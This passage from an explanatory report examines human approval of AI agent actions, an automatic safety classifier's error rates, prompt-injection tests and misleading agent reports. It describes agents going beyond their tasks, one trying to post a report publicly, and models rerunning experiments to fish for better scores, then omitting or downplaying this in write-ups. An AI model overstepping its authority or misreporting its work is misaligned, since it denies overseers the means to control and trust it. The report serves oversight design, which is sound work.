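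Fatigue can't be the main problem, because 83% of the early commands got through too. Many testers may never have read the prompts closely or recognised the danger. If so, cutting 60 requests a day to ten won't make reviewers as attentive as I assumed in the example.

The testers were also working in a study environment, where mistakes had no consequences for them. Someone protecting a real client database would probably do better than 13.6%. The experiment is strong evidence that an approval prompt doesn't guarantee a review, but its exact rate shouldn't be applied to other people or other work.

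### Letting software approve the routine actions

Anthropic's automatic reviewer is part of "auto mode", which became the default for new Claude Code sessions on its main individual and team plans in August 2026. It sorts actions by risk:

1. Tools that can only read or search run without review, as do actions that the user has specifically allowed.
2. Edits to files inside the project also run without review, because the user can see and undo them with version control.
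3. Everything else goes to a classifier, which is itself a language model. This includes shell commands, web requests and changes to files elsewhere.

The classifier first makes a quick yes-or-no decision, leaning toward blocking. If it flags an action, it examines the same material again, this time writing out its reasoning. It sees only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so the agent can't persuade the classifier to make a bad decision, and removes tool results so text planted in a web page can't reach it.

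When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, a person has to take over. In one case inside Anthropic, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. The classifier blocked the attempt, and the user decided what to do next.

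Anthropic reported these error rates for an early version:

| Test | Quick check alone | Both checks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harmless actions blocked, out of 10,000 by Anthropic staff | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real actions that exceeded the user's request and got through, out of 52 | 6.6% | 17% |
| Invented attempts to leak data that got through, out of 1,000 | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second check makes auto mode much less annoying, but it also lets through more of the dangerous actions. The 17% is the most relevant figure for proactive agents because it comes from real cases of an agent taking too much initiative. It is also the least certain, since it is based on only about nine misses, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

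In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed code change hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the shared history. Anthropic tried to fix this by rewording the classifier's prompt, but every change did more harm than good.

Later tests covered other kinds of failure. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted invented attacks into records of real coding work. After Anthropic gave the classifier more information about its surroundings, the share of attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7%. These attacks were deliberately difficult, so 7% isn't an estimate of the miss rate in ordinary use.

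Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to run 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of the three Claude models in auto mode. Most of this resistance came from the models rather than auto mode, since an average of only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with permission checks off. OpenAI's similar reviewer for Codex made a larger difference, cutting the success rate against GPT-5.6 Sol from 19% to 6%. OpenAI has since updated the reviewer.

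The evidence from real use is weaker. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode and may have kept manual approval for riskier work. The figures also don't measure how often harm occurs in unflagged sessions.

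The second group of actions can skip review because version control makes a bad edit to code easy to find and reverse. An office agent couldn't copy this design unchanged, because there is no comparable way to undo an email to the finance director.

### How often should an agent ask?

The best reason to ask often is that the user knows things that no record contains. If the consultant agreed a new price with the bakery by phone, neither the agent nor a classifier can tell that a proposed discount is out of date, but the consultant would see it at once. The classifier's most common mistake was also misjudging what the user had consented to, on which the user is the authority. Chase adds that approval makes it safer to put an agent to work early, because someone sees each email before it goes out, and that the agent can learn from the corrections.

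Frequent approval also limits the damage from a misunderstanding. Requiring approval for deletions would have limited the damage to Yue's inbox, and she would only have needed to notice that the agent was asking to delete emails.

But with each harmless request, people learn to say yes. Their approval then provides little protection, while the builder and the user both believe that someone is checking. Frequent requests can also lead people to remove the approval step. Gusto, a payroll software company, adopted auto mode because its engineers were so tired of prompts that they were moving toward bypassing permission checks entirely.

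The testers' results are evidence against frequent approval, at least for routine commands. They also suggest that a person would add little as a second check on the classifier, since testers had blocked only six of the 116 dangerous commands that auto mode allowed.

That doesn't settle the matter for a consultant approving letters to clients, because a letter in plain English is easier to judge than a shell command and the consultant knows the client. The 39% rejection rate for plans suggests that people engage with requests that are infrequent and easy to understand. An office agent might therefore ask once about its plan for the bakery, show the consultant every letter before sending it, and file its own notes without asking. Even Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in fewer interruptions, recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. *Anthropic Measures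 AI Agent Autonomy in Real-World Use* (2026) reports that the company's February study advised policymakers to make sure people can intervene, without imposing rigid controls.

### Reports that leave things out

An agent that asks people less often has to explain more of its work afterwards. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, October 2026) describes an experiment in which Epoch AI relied on models to report their own research. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each received 3,000 GPU-hours to invent a better way of training a language model. The researchers compared the results with a recent technique that neither model had seen.

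Sol achieved 15% of that technique's gain, after an adjustment for its slower training, and Fable 5 achieved no real gain. Both write-ups implied success. The models had repeated nearly identical training runs, which makes a good score by chance more likely. If a method does nothing and its scores vary randomly with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will beat the average by about 1.5 points. Fable 5 described its reruns in its working notes as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left its reruns out of its write-up entirely.

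Both write-ups also described their methods at length but barely acknowledged the existing work behind them. Owen and Bye don't consider the write-ups directly untrue. This kind of misreporting is hard to catch because a reader could confirm every sentence and still reach the wrong conclusion. The researchers found the problem by reading the models' transcripts and had to check each result themselves.

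An agent's report can also misstate what it did. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond its task without checking back. It did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one on staying within its authorised scope and one on reporting the actions it had taken (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*).

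That comparison doesn't show how often the model misreported its work. But the combination is especially bad for an agent that runs unattended, as Jackson (2026) also observes in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*. If the consultant's agent emailed the bakery without permission and then left the email out of its morning report, the consultant might first hear of it from the finance director.

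Admitting uncertainty is also more useful than giving a confident wrong answer. Researchers at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, whom Clark quotes in the newsletter *Import AI*, point out that people who rely on a confident wrong number can't tell it from a right one. An agent that reports "I found no sign that the bakery wants to leave, but I couldn't open the shared folder" instead of "The bakery is happy" gives the consultant something to check.

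### Checking a claim without redoing the work

Many claims take much less time to check than to produce, provided the agent supplies the right evidence:

| Claim in the report | Evidence that makes it quick to check |
| --- | --- |
| "I sent no messages" | The harness's list of every call to a tool that can send |
| "The price is fixed until 31 March" | A link to clause 4, with its exact words |
| "All the tests pass" | Test results that the harness recorded for the final version of the code |
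| "The new method scores two points higher" | The scores of every run, including the abandoned ones |
| "Nobody at the bakery has mentioned leaving" | The search terms, the mailboxes and dates covered, and the number of messages found |

The evidence should come from the harness or the original source wherever possible, because a model that omits something from its report can also omit it from its evidence. Without calling the model, a harness can add a few lines to every report, such as "emails sent: 0, files changed: 2, failed calls: 1". These lines would reveal an email that the agent didn't report. They only cover actions that pass through the harness, so if an agent can run its own code, reviewers also need a record of its network connections.

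For longer reports, the consultant can check a few random claims, plus any where a mistake would be serious. In Epoch AI's experiment, a list of all the training runs would have shown the reruns without anyone repeating the research.

Claims that something doesn't exist are the hardest to check, because no single document proves them. The consultant can at least test the search with an email they remember. If the finance director's message of 3 November isn't among the results, the search was too narrow.
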